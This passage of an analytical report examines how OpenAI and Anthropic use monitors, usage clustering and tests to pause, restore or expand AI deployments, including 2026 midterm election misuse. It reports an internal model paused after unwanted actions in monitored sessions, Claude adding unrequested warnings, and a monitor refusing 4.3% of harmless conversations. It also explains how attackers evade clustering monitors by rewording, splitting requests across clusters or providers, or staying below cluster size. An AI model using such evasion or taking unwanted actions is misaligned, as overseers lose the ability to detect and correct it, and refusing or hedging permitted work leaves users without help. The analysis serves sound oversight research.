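- They made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done and what the monitor had stopped.

OpenAI's monitor can interrupt a model during a task, while Anthropic's hierarchical summarization reports on past activity. That difference matters if a single unwanted action, such as publishing private work, is hard to undo.

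To decide whether the model could return, OpenAI staff recreated a few situations in which it had misbehaved and ran it again with new protections. The protections caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since.

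The evidence for the return is weaker than the evidence for the pause. OpenAI does not say how many situations it recreated or what proportion of the actions the safeguards caught. The situations came from incidents that staff already knew about, so they could not show how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one. The model's behavior also varies between runs, so some of the improvement could have been chance.

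The pause was a deployment decision because it withdrew the model from everyone who had been using it, even though those users worked for OpenAI. What staff saw in monitored sessions prompted the pause, but OpenAI does not say whether a person or an automated system first noticed each incident. It also gives no dates for the incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the company took to recognise them.

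With so few users, OpenAI had little need for clustering. Staff could examine the sessions directly, and one serious incident was enough to justify a pause.

### Which signals changed a deployment

In September 2026, OpenAI also decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The public had never used the model, so customer complaints and clusters of customer conversations could not have prompted the decision.

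Together with the other cases, it gives six decisions for which a developer has named at least a general reason.

| Deployment | Decision | Signal the developer named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, November 2025 | Expand to all Max subscribers | Fewer successful attacks in tests |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Release generally on paid plans | Stronger defences and test results, with some attack examples from monitoring |
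| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Withdraw | Early usage, internal signals and user feedback |
| Long-horizon model, 2026 | Pause internal use | Unwanted actions in monitored sessions |
| Long-horizon model, 2026 | Restore limited use | Tests based on earlier incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Hold back from release | Safety concerns before public use |

In these cases, developers justified wider access mainly with tests and withdrew access from existing users because of incidents during use. This is sensible because a developer can show improvement by comparing results on the same test before and after a change, while one serious incident may be enough reason to stop a deployment.

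Clusters are less convenient for justifying either an expansion or a halt. They are weak support for an expansion because they cannot prove that a harm is absent. They can justify a halt only after someone has read the conversations and confirmed the problem. By then, the company may attribute its decision to the investigation without mentioning the cluster that prompted it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in these accounts that it delayed, narrowed or expanded a release because of cluster findings. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that research using its clustering tool "can inform the guardrails" and gave its work on the emotional effects of using Claude as an example. This statement concerns the design of safeguards, and Anthropic did not connect it to the timing or extent of a release.

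The public record is incomplete, and clusters may have influenced decisions that neither company has explained. The announcements leave out much of what staff considered, and companies have reasons to keep some of it private, including protecting customers' privacy and not helping attackers. Delays are especially hard to trace. If Anthropic had put off one of the Chrome expansions by a month because of a worrying cluster, the release notes would show only the later date.

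## The 2026 US midterms

By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Anthropic had been using Clio for two years and had recently renamed it Anthropic Insights. In 2024, the company disclosed the tool and its election findings five weeks after the vote, but in 2026 it published usage figures nearly three weeks before. The figures are good evidence of what ordinary users wanted from Claude but weak evidence about misuse, because the published rate of rule-breaking amounts to about five conversations.

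### Tests and safeguards in April

Anthropic described its preparations in a post on 24 April. Classifiers screened for possible violations and the threat intelligence team investigated coordinated abuse, as they did all year. Most of the figures in the post came from tests of how Claude responded to requests that staff had prepared.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response to 600 single prompts | 100% | 99.8% |
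| Appropriate response in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |
| Searching the web when asked about the midterms | 92% | 95% |
| Treating opposing political views evenly | 95% | 96% |

Of the 600 prompts, 300 were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude had to refuse the harmful ones and help with the rest, so a model that refused everything would have scored 50%. Sonnet's score of 99.8% means it gave one wrong response. Opus made no mistakes, but a model that complied with 1% of harmful requests would have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300.

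Claude scored lower in the simulated influence operations, which imitated a propagandist's tactics over several turns of conversation. A propagandist might ask Claude to invent a few people, then to give them opinions, then to write posts in their voices. No single request has to look alarming, which may partly explain the lower scores.

Before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When testers removed the safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic thought both would still need substantial human direction. It does not say that the results affected either launch.

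These scores don't measure how often real users make such requests. Anthropic says it based the 600 prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, so staff may have drawn on observed use when writing them. It doesn't say whether any examples came from clustering.

By October, newer Claude models scored 99% for treating political views evenly. Outside testers still found faults, according to Financial Express (2026). Two groups reported that Claude added unrequested warnings or opposing arguments, for example in an email supporting a cause. A third, the Foundation for American Innovation, found that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. Anthropic said it was working on these problems.

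### What Americans asked Claude in September

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (14 October 2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations. Financial Express describes them as a random sample of US conversations from 21 to 27 September, five to six weeks before the vote. Multiplying the published shares by 250,000 gives the approximate number of each kind of conversation.

| Kind of conversation | Share of US conversations on Claude.ai | Approximate number in the sample |
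|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaking Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

Most political conversations were requests for information. People followed the news, researched candidates, did coursework and weighed arguments about policy. In about 2% of the election conversations (25 of 1,275), people asked Claude for a voting recommendation.

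Pew Research Center's survey report *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), however, says that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information in mid-October. Of these, 40% wanted suggestions for how to make their choices, and the same share wanted practical information, such as where to vote.

Both results can be right, because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Suppose a voter has 20 conversations about the election and asks for a suggestion in one of them. That voter counts toward Pew's 40%, but only 5% of that voter's conversations include a request for a suggestion. Pew also asked about all chatbots, and its question was broader, since someone can seek help choosing without asking which candidate to pick.

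The figures are also relevant to the privacy of political conversations. By 2026 Anthropic could evidently select American users' conversations for analysis and publish the results, although the 2024 paper on Clio had said the system did not support analysis based on geography.

### Whether clustering produced the figures

Anthropic credits the analysis to Anthropic Insights, but the percentages may not have come from clustering. Staff could have produced all four figures by counting the model's answers to a few yes-or-no questions about each conversation.

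The lowest figure is unlikely to have come from clusters. Five scattered violations would end up inside much larger groups, and the research version of the tool would probably remove a group of only five. Most likely, a model classified each conversation by checking it against Anthropic's election rules. These checks would be separate from the classifiers that monitor live conversations and can stop a reply. Clustering may have helped with the descriptions of ordinary use, such as following the news or dealing with government services.

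If this is right, the 0.002% leaves out any unknown unknown that did not happen to break an existing rule.

Small errors by the model could also change the result considerably. If it wrongly marked one in 100,000 harmless conversations as a violation, a sample of this size would include two or three false cases, about half the reported total. If it missed half the real violations, the true number would be twice the reported total.

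### What five violations can show

Even with perfect labels, five cases leave a lot of uncertainty about how common violations were. When events are rare and the sample is random, the number that turns up approximately follows a Poisson distribution. Let $X$ be the number of violations in a sample of 250,000 and $\lambda$ the average number in many such samples. The limits of a 95% interval are the values that satisfy

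$$
P(X\ge 5\mid \lambda_{\text{low}})=0.025
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
P(X\le 5\mid \lambda_{\text{high}})=0.025 .
$$

The lower and upper limits are 1.6 and 11.7, so the data are consistent with an average of roughly 2 to 12 violations per 250,000 conversations, or between one in 154,000 and one in 21,000. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since four or six violations would also round to 0.002%.

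The interval describes one week in September. A single busy operation could have raised the rate the following week.

Five conversations are also too few for a meaningful cluster, particularly if they concern different subjects, such as a false claim about polling hours and an attempt to impersonate an official. At the September rates, a targeted run on 100,000 election conversations would have given analysts about 390 violations, provided the screener recognised them as election-related.

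The sample also left out some traffic in which a serious operation might appear. It covered US conversations on the consumer app, so it would miss propagandists abroad unless they appeared to be in the United States. It would also miss software that used Claude through the API. Anthropic's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how rarely American consumers broke the election rules in one week, but it does not measure foreign interference.

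A low percentage can still represent a good deal of misuse on a large service. At 0.002%, 100 million conversations would contain 2,000 violations.

### Why the rates for 2024 and 2026 are hard to compare

Anthropic prohibited political campaigning in 2024, and campaigning made up most of the election activity it removed that autumn. Verdict's *Anthropic introduces election policies for AI chatbot Claude* reported that users risked a permanent ban if the company's new detection system flagged them for campaigning. By April 2026 the company was treating requests for campaign content as legitimate in its tests, and in October it said it had recently published a guide to help campaigns use Claude within the rules.

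Anthropic still prohibited some campaign work, including automated campaign messages, personalised targeting and asking for votes, according to Prem and Kshirsagar's (2026) comparison of AI companies' election policies in 2024 and 2026. A volunteer who wanted help with a leaflet on a candidate's housing policy would probably have broken the rules in 2024 but not in 2026. If the September sample contained ten such requests, applying the 2024 rules would have raised the number of violations from 5 to 15 with no change in user behaviour.

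Anthropic's figures for the two elections also measure different things. Anthropic took about 100 enforcement actions worldwide over the year it reviewed in 2024, whereas the 2026 figure covers requests from one country in one week. Claude may refuse a request without Anthropic acting against the account, and one ban may stop hundreds of requests.

Comparing companies is also hard because their policies prohibit different things. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for planning, translation and everyday writing, but prohibits what it calls scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate. A developer that objects mainly to mass-produced campaign messages will report fewer violations than one that prohibits any request for votes.

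### Product changes before the vote

Along with the usage figures, Anthropic announced two deployment decisions. Claude would soon answer questions about polling places and voter identification directly, using information that the nonprofit Democracy Works collects from state and local election sources. It would also show official vote counts on election night and in the following days.

Anthropic probably did not build the feature in response to demand for voting information in September, though its announcement could give that impression. It had been directing people to TurboVote, which Democracy Works runs, since 2024, and in April 2026 it promised a similar banner for the midterms. The September sample ended only 17 days before the company announced the new answers, which left little time to notice a need, agree on a source and prepare a feature for release.

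OpenAI had also announced before the autumn that it would put Democracy Works' information into ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as using the organisation's information. Competition may have encouraged Anthropic to go beyond a banner, and developers already know, without a clustering run, that people ask where to vote before an election. Anthropic certainly planned the banner before it took the September sample, and probably the direct answers too. Earlier observations of how people used Claude may have influenced either decision.

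By 20 October, OpenAI's voting information was live, and the company had begun using a cartoon style for images that showed election interference or might discourage people from voting. It wanted to reduce the risk that people would mistake an imagined scene for evidence. OpenAI described the cartoon style as a precaution and did not cite any misuse it had observed.

### The operations centres

On 29 October, five days before the vote, OpenAI opened a centre to monitor election misuse. In the New York Times article *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, Myers (2026) described more than a dozen people working around the clock in a San Francisco conference room. A second centre operated in Washington, and company officials said that scores of employees took part. Staff watched for misleading text, false images, cyberattacks and influence operations.

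The staff examined ChatGPT prompts that automated systems had flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the election. They were searching for listed harms, but they may also have noticed something unexpected.

Round-the-clock staffing can shorten only part of the detection delay. If a system takes two days to flag a new account and the flag then waits a day for a reviewer, a permanently staffed centre might cut the wait for review to an hour, but the system would still take two days to flag the account. If the system never flags the account, extra reviewers won't help unless an investigator or outsider supplies a lead. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, the company's investigators described their job as catching what its other systems had missed.

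OpenAI had kept up its normal monitoring all year and had already disclosed several influence operations by the time the centre opened, five days before the election. The centre added staff and attention for the final days. Starting to look only then would have been late, because operations may take months to build an audience. The European Commission's guidelines recommend that the largest platforms have protective measures working at least a month before an electoral period.

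Anthropic also set up its first "war room", as Myers calls it, with analysts in San Francisco, New York and Washington. He doesn't say when it opened or whether its analysts read clusters, flagged conversations or both.

Both companies depended partly on social media platforms. OpenAI could ban an account that wrote false posts, but only the platform could remove the posts, so OpenAI notified platforms when it identified material intended for them. Myers points out that Meta had opened an election war room in 2018, but that it and other platforms had since cut back their election disinformation teams. Warnings from an AI developer are less useful if few people at the platforms have time to act on them.

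When Myers wrote his article, OpenAI had not disclosed any operation aimed specifically at the midterms.

### The Russian and Iranian networks

On 8 October OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts traced to Russia and Iran. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes two elaborate operations, but neither appears to have been about the midterms.

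The Russian operation ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and interfere in the politics of several countries there. Local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. OpenAI placed the operation in the fifth of six categories on the Breakout Scale because politicians in several countries had publicly responded to it. This was the first operation OpenAI had placed in that category. The election networks OpenAI disrupted in 2024 were all in the second.

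OpenAI learned about the organisation from internal reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT. Such material can reveal an operation's purpose more clearly than its public posts. It can also be misleading, because these operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely claim credit for.

The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to edit articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to news outlets. Nearly 100 articles appeared under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI put this part of the campaign in the fourth category because about a dozen real outlets had published or syndicated the work. The operators' comments on social media attracted far less attention. The articles might have influenced American readers, but CNA reports no evidence that the operators wanted to affect the vote.

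The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so if the operators used ChatGPT from the beginning, OpenAI took about 15 months to stop them. OpenAI may have detected them sooner, because investigators sometimes watch an operation before banning it. CNA does not report how OpenAI found either network.

Clustering might well have grouped the fake journalists with real freelancers, who also ask for help with articles and pitches. The better clue was that the same operators wrote under several names.

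An earlier case shows how hard it can be to tell which operations concern an election. In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning two groups of accounts, probably from China. One produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres raised families' electricity bills, and the other criticised US tariffs. OpenAI described these as attempts to manipulate debates about technology policy. In November several communities voted on measures to restrict data centres, and 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the accounts with these votes. But in June a screener looking for conversations about elections could easily have rejected a complaint about electricity bills that became relevant to a ballot measure five months later.

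The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* reports that Anthropic clamped down on foreign networks using AI to fabricate news, but this is unconfirmed. The article gives no number, date or method, and neither Financial Express nor CNA mentions such action in its report on the same announcement.

### Election day and its aftermath

Political use rose as the vote approached, as Anthropic had predicted. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that on election day about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. The election share had grown about tenfold since September. Other political use stayed at around 5% of all conversations, so nearly all of the increase came from people asking about the election.

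In the heading of its section on safeguards, Anthropic says misuse "remained rare", but it could have risen sharply and still been rare. If violations made up 0.4% of election conversations on election day, as they did in September, they would have made up about 0.02% of all US conversations. That is ten times the earlier rate, but still one conversation in 5,000.

Most users wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures than in other contests. The 25 requests for recommendations in September would have been too few to show this pattern. A voter who knows nothing about two candidates for judge may rely heavily on Claude's answer, so developers could test Claude on obscure local contests as well as well-known Senate races.

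Evidence available soon after the vote suggested that foreign interference was limited. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that US intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others, but these appeared minimal and did not surge around election day. A New York Times article by Volz and Barnes, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, linked Russia to campaigns against Democrats that gained little traction. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found three groups of accounts linked to China that attracted attention mostly from within their own circles.

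The Cato Institute regards the quiet election as further evidence that people exaggerate the danger of AI disinformation and underestimate voters. The low reach of the known operations supports that view. It is much harder to tell how much the developers' monitoring contributed. Foreign governments may have tried less hard than expected, safeguards may have stopped some operations early, or audiences may have ignored them. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that other attempts might have gone unnoticed and come to light only much later.

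The most conspicuous use of AI was in open political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly sponsored by Republicans. More than $187 million was spent promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. CNA doesn't say which tools the campaigns used, so these figures can't be used to judge how well OpenAI or Anthropic enforced their rules. They do show that a developer could stop every covert operation on its own service and still have little effect on how much AI-generated material voters see.

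*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) presents preliminary results from an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, which found that ChatGPT's answers changed after the vote. Participants in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent the same political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The researchers tested 160 users before the election and 167 between 11 and 14 November.

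Before the vote, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to people who named a political priority and asked for voting advice. Afterwards, when people asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616, or 5.5%, and most of the suggestions favoured Democrats. The share of answers about voting advice that cited Democracy Works fell from 78% to zero.

OpenAI may have changed a setting once the election was over. The new wording may also have affected the answers, because ChatGPT could treat a question about a past vote as less sensitive and have less reason to cite current voting information. Either way, the change was in the answers, so clustering users' requests would probably not have revealed it.

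## How quickly clustering can reveal a new misuse

Clio can show analysts a new kind of misuse only after enough people have tried it. The wait depends mainly on how common the misuse is and how much traffic the developer examines. A simple calculation gives a range from half a day to several months. Anthropic's accounts of Clio do not include a measured delay for any run, so outsiders cannot check the calculation against a real case.

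### The steps in the delay

Several things have to happen before staff recognise a misuse through clustering. Users have to produce enough cases, the developer has to sample them, and the screener has to let them through. The cases then have to end up in the same cluster, and an analyst has to notice it. Finally, a reviewer has to read some of the conversations to confirm the problem.

The expected time for enough cases to accumulate is

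$$
t=\frac{m}{r\,f\,s\,p}
$$

where $m$ is the number of cases needed for a visible cluster, $r$ is the number of conversations per day, and $f$ is the share of them that the developer samples. The screener's recall, $s$, is the share of relevant cases that it lets through, and $p$ is the prevalence of the misuse among all conversations. The bottom of the fraction is the number of cases that reach the clustering step each day.

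Suppose a service has one million conversations a day, 0.002% of them involve a new misuse (the same rate as in the earlier screening example), and a cluster becomes visible once it has 100 cases. That is 20 cases a day. If the developer screens all traffic and the screener misses nothing, the cluster becomes visible after 5 days. If the developer samples 10% of conversations, only two cases a day reach the clustering step, and the wait is 50 days. If the screener missed a fifth of the cases, the waits would be 6.25 and 62.5 days.

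These figures are averages. If the users act independently, the wait that averages 50 days will usually be between about 40 and 60. With an average wait, a misuse that began after 14 September 2026 would not form a visible cluster until after the vote on 3 November.

The share of conversations sampled is the easiest part of the formula for a developer to change. At the 2024 price of Claude 3 Haiku, reading a million 1,000-token conversations a day costs about $250, and reading a tenth of them costs $25. In this example, spending the extra $225 a day would make the cluster appear 45 days sooner. A larger service would pay more, but if the misuse were equally common there, it would also collect cases faster.

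The screener cannot make cases of a new misuse accumulate faster, because it can only filter cases out, but it makes the resulting cluster easier for analysts to notice. Over five days the service handles five million conversations. Without the screener, at 100 conversations per cluster, analysts would have 50,000 titles to read, and perhaps only one would describe the misuse. If 0.5% of conversations concern the election, the screener leaves 25,000 conversations and 250 titles, which one person could read in a morning.

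The schedule adds to the delay. If the developer runs Clio once a week, an average of three and a half days will pass between the hundredth case and the next run. Staff then need time to read the titles, examine the accounts and decide whether anyone has broken a rule.

### Bursts, slow starts and rewording

The formula assumes that the misuse continues at a steady rate and that all of it falls into one cluster. Changing either assumption can change the result substantially.

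| Hypothetical misuse | Traffic examined | Cases reaching each cluster per day | Days to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of 2,000 cases in a day | 10% | 200 | 0.5 |
| 20 cases a day | All | 20 | 5 |
| 20 cases a day | 10% | 2 | 50 |
| One case a day, doubling every week | All | 1, then rising | 24 |
| One case a day, doubling every week | 10% | 0.1, then rising | 47 |
| 20 cases a day, split over five clusters | All | 4 | 25 |
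| 20 cases a day, split over five clusters | 10% | 0.4 | 250 |

The burst might come from 500 automated accounts that each start four conversations on the same subject. A 10% sample would catch about 200 of these 2,000 conversations, enough to form a visible cluster within half a day. Clustering suits this kind of abuse, which resembles the search-engine spam network of 2024. But if the burst contained only 500 conversations, the sample would catch about 50, too few for a visible cluster, and waiting would not add more once the burst was over.

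A new misuse may also start slowly, as a few people discover it and others copy them. If the number of cases grows at a steady daily rate $g$, and $a$ cases a day reach the clustering step at the start, the wait is

$$
t=\frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{g\,m}{a}\right).
$$

A misuse that doubles every week has a $g$ of about 0.099. Starting from one case a day, it takes 24 days to form a visible cluster if the developer examines all traffic and 47 days with a 10% sample. Examining ten times as much traffic only halves the wait, because growth makes up for part of the smaller sample. The difference in harm is larger, since about 100 cases will have occurred by the time the cluster appears if the developer examines all traffic, and about 1,000 with the 10% sample.

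Unlike a burst, rewording can delay detection. If people describe the same activity in different ways, the embedding model may place their requests in different clusters, each of which fills more slowly. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), six testers spent two months attacking a monitor that used clustering. They could split one attack among neighbouring clusters and delay its review by rewording their requests. In response, the researchers made the monitor compare each request with several related clusters instead of one.

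An operator can also split requests between AI companies. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio might miss misuse spread subtly across requests to different models. If half of the requests go to another developer, the misuse is half as prevalent on each service and takes both companies twice as long to detect, unless they share what they find.

### Why the number of clusters is secret

The value of $m$ depends on how finely the developer divides its traffic. If a sample of one million conversations has 10,000 clusters, the average cluster contains 100 conversations. A misuse with a prevalence of 0.002% accounts for 20 conversations in that sample, and they will probably end up in a larger cluster about something else. With 50,000 clusters, the average size is 20, so the misuse has a better chance of getting its own cluster, but analysts have five times as many titles to read.

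The number of clusters, $k$, also has to grow with the sample. Suppose analysts combine 50 days of traffic in one run but keep the $k$ they used for five days. There will be ten times as many cases of the misuse, but also ten times as many ordinary conversations in each cluster, so the misuse will be no easier to see.

Tamkin and colleagues keep the values secret to avoid helping people evade detection. A person who knew $k$ and could estimate the sample size would know roughly how large the average cluster is, and could slow an operation down to stay below that size.

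This is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders then can't calculate the delay for Anthropic's own service. The 100 cases in the example come from the cluster size that the Clio paper assumes in its cost estimate, and the real threshold may be much higher or lower. Anthropic could show an independent auditor the current settings. It could also publish the delays in past cases, which would reveal less because Anthropic can change $k$ afterwards.

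### What it means to find nothing

If a developer runs Clio and sees no suspicious cluster, misuse may still be present but too rare to show, even if the pipeline makes no errors. Pipeline errors or deliberate evasion could also hide harmful behaviour, which Tamkin and colleagues give as a reason for using other methods alongside Clio.

Suppose analysts examine $n$ random conversations, would recognise every case of the misuse, and find none. If the true prevalence is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%:

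$$
(1-p)^n=0.05
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
p\approx\frac{3}{n}.
$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations puts the upper bound at 0.003%, or 30 cases a day on a service with a million daily conversations. That is higher than the 0.002% in the example, so the analysts could not rule out the misuse without a sample of about 150,000 conversations with no cases.

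The bound assumes that analysts would recognise every case. If they recognised only one in ten, it would be ten times higher, at $30/n$. When a type of misuse is unanticipated, nobody can say what fraction of cases analysts would recognise.

The absence of a cluster is even weaker evidence. If a cluster becomes visible at 100 cases, its absence suggests only that the sample contained fewer than 100, and the 95% bound rises to about $117/n$. For 100,000 conversations, that is nearly 0.12%, or 1,170 cases a day on the example service. The rule of three fits a count in which a model checks every conversation much better than it fits a clustering run. Anthropic probably used that kind of count to arrive at about five violations before the 2026 midterms.

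A single extreme case never forms a cluster, so the formula gives no waiting time for it, and other safeguards have to catch it.

### Dates from real cases

For their study of general use, Tamkin and colleagues sampled one million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024, or 125,000 a day. A misuse that occurs in 0.002% of conversations would have appeared about 20 times in that sample. At the same daily rate, collecting 100 cases would have taken 40 days. Anthropic may examine more traffic when it looks for misuse.

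Publication dates can't replace a measured detection delay, as a 2025 espionage case illustrates. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

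Over the ten days after detection, investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Anthropic made the case public on 13 November. Using that date to measure the detection delay would overstate it by about two months, because the company already knew about the misuse.

The true delay is unknown because Anthropic does not say when the group started using Claude. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and Anthropic says this kept them hidden long enough to launch the campaign. Eventually, it writes, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It does not say what detected the attack, which could have been a classifier, an investigator or a cluster. Brown and colleagues state that Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence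 from separate sessions, but this claim does not appear in Anthropic's report.

Recognising the attack was probably harder than finding enough cases to detect it. The group's software broke each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate separately, and a cluster of them could easily pass for ordinary security testing. Anthropic says the group made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, correcting a rate of thousands per second that it had published a day earlier. At two requests a second, 100 requests take less than a minute, although many of them may belong to one conversation.

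Some attacks are over before clustering could help the victim. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If a cluster appeared five days later, it might still protect the next target. In the same group of cases, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. That is how long the misuse lasted, which may differ from how long Anthropic took to notice it.

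Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and says it found them through automated safeguards and investigations, but the total does not show how fast either one worked. OpenAI's 24-hour response in India involved a network that outsiders had already described.

### Research on faster detection

Clustering requests as they arrive, instead of waiting for the next run, can shorten the delay. Brown and colleagues built such a monitor for attacks that divide one hacking task among several accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is similar enough. When enough suspicion has built up in a cluster, a language model checks the most suspicious requests together to determine whether they belong to an attack. A few moderately suspicious requests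 can trigger this review, without waiting for 100 cases.

In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 85% of attacks, compared with 68% for a monitor that judged each conversation separately. It also caught them after about 30% fewer attacker steps. But it refused 4.3% of the harmless conversations, though the other monitor would have had to refuse 9% of them to catch as many attacks. On a service with a million conversations a day, a 4.3% rate would mean about 43,000 wrongful refusals, compared with 20 harmful conversations in the earlier example.

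The advantage was smaller with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one than with ten. In the example, the ratio is 50,000 to one, far higher than any ratio tested. Brown and colleagues also told the monitor to look for cyber misuse, so their results apply to a known danger that attackers had hidden. The results do not show how quickly the system would find a harm that nobody had listed.

Clusters that persist from day to day would also make growth easier to measure. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes such a system for customer complaints. A model assigns new complaints to existing clusters, and the system can later split or merge those clusters. But in misuse detection, a new abuse could go unnoticed in an old cluster until something prompts a split.

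New subjects are also harder to cluster, because an embedding model learns from text collected before a certain date. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) argues that clustering with a fixed embedding model is weak at discovering topics missing from the model's training data. The embedding model that Clio used in 2024 dated from 2022 or earlier. It could still place a plain description of a new activity near similar descriptions, but it might misjudge new names and slang.

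Cohen and colleagues' system, developed at Google, doesn't use embeddings. A language model writes a summary and keywords for each conversation, proposes topics from the most common keywords, and assigns the conversations to those topics. This should handle new vocabulary better, but a new misuse still has to be common enough for its keywords to be included. The system also works on fixed batches of data. Cohen and colleagues say that updating the topics continuously, while telling real trends from noise, remains an open problem.

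A list of known harms can also make new ones harder to find. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) studied online promotion of illegal goods and services and found that ordinary clustering tended to produce groups that were too broad. The researchers then had a language model label the material, and they grouped the labels. When they gave the model a list of known categories and allowed it to add others, they found two new categories. Without the list they found eight, including illegal lending and software piracy. The material was advertising, so the numbers may not apply to chatbot conversations, but the result suggests that a safety team should run at least some searches without showing the model its existing policy.

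Even if staff detected coordinated behaviour faster, they would still have to work out its purpose. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, points out that a customer testing a model from ten accounts can look just like someone copying it.
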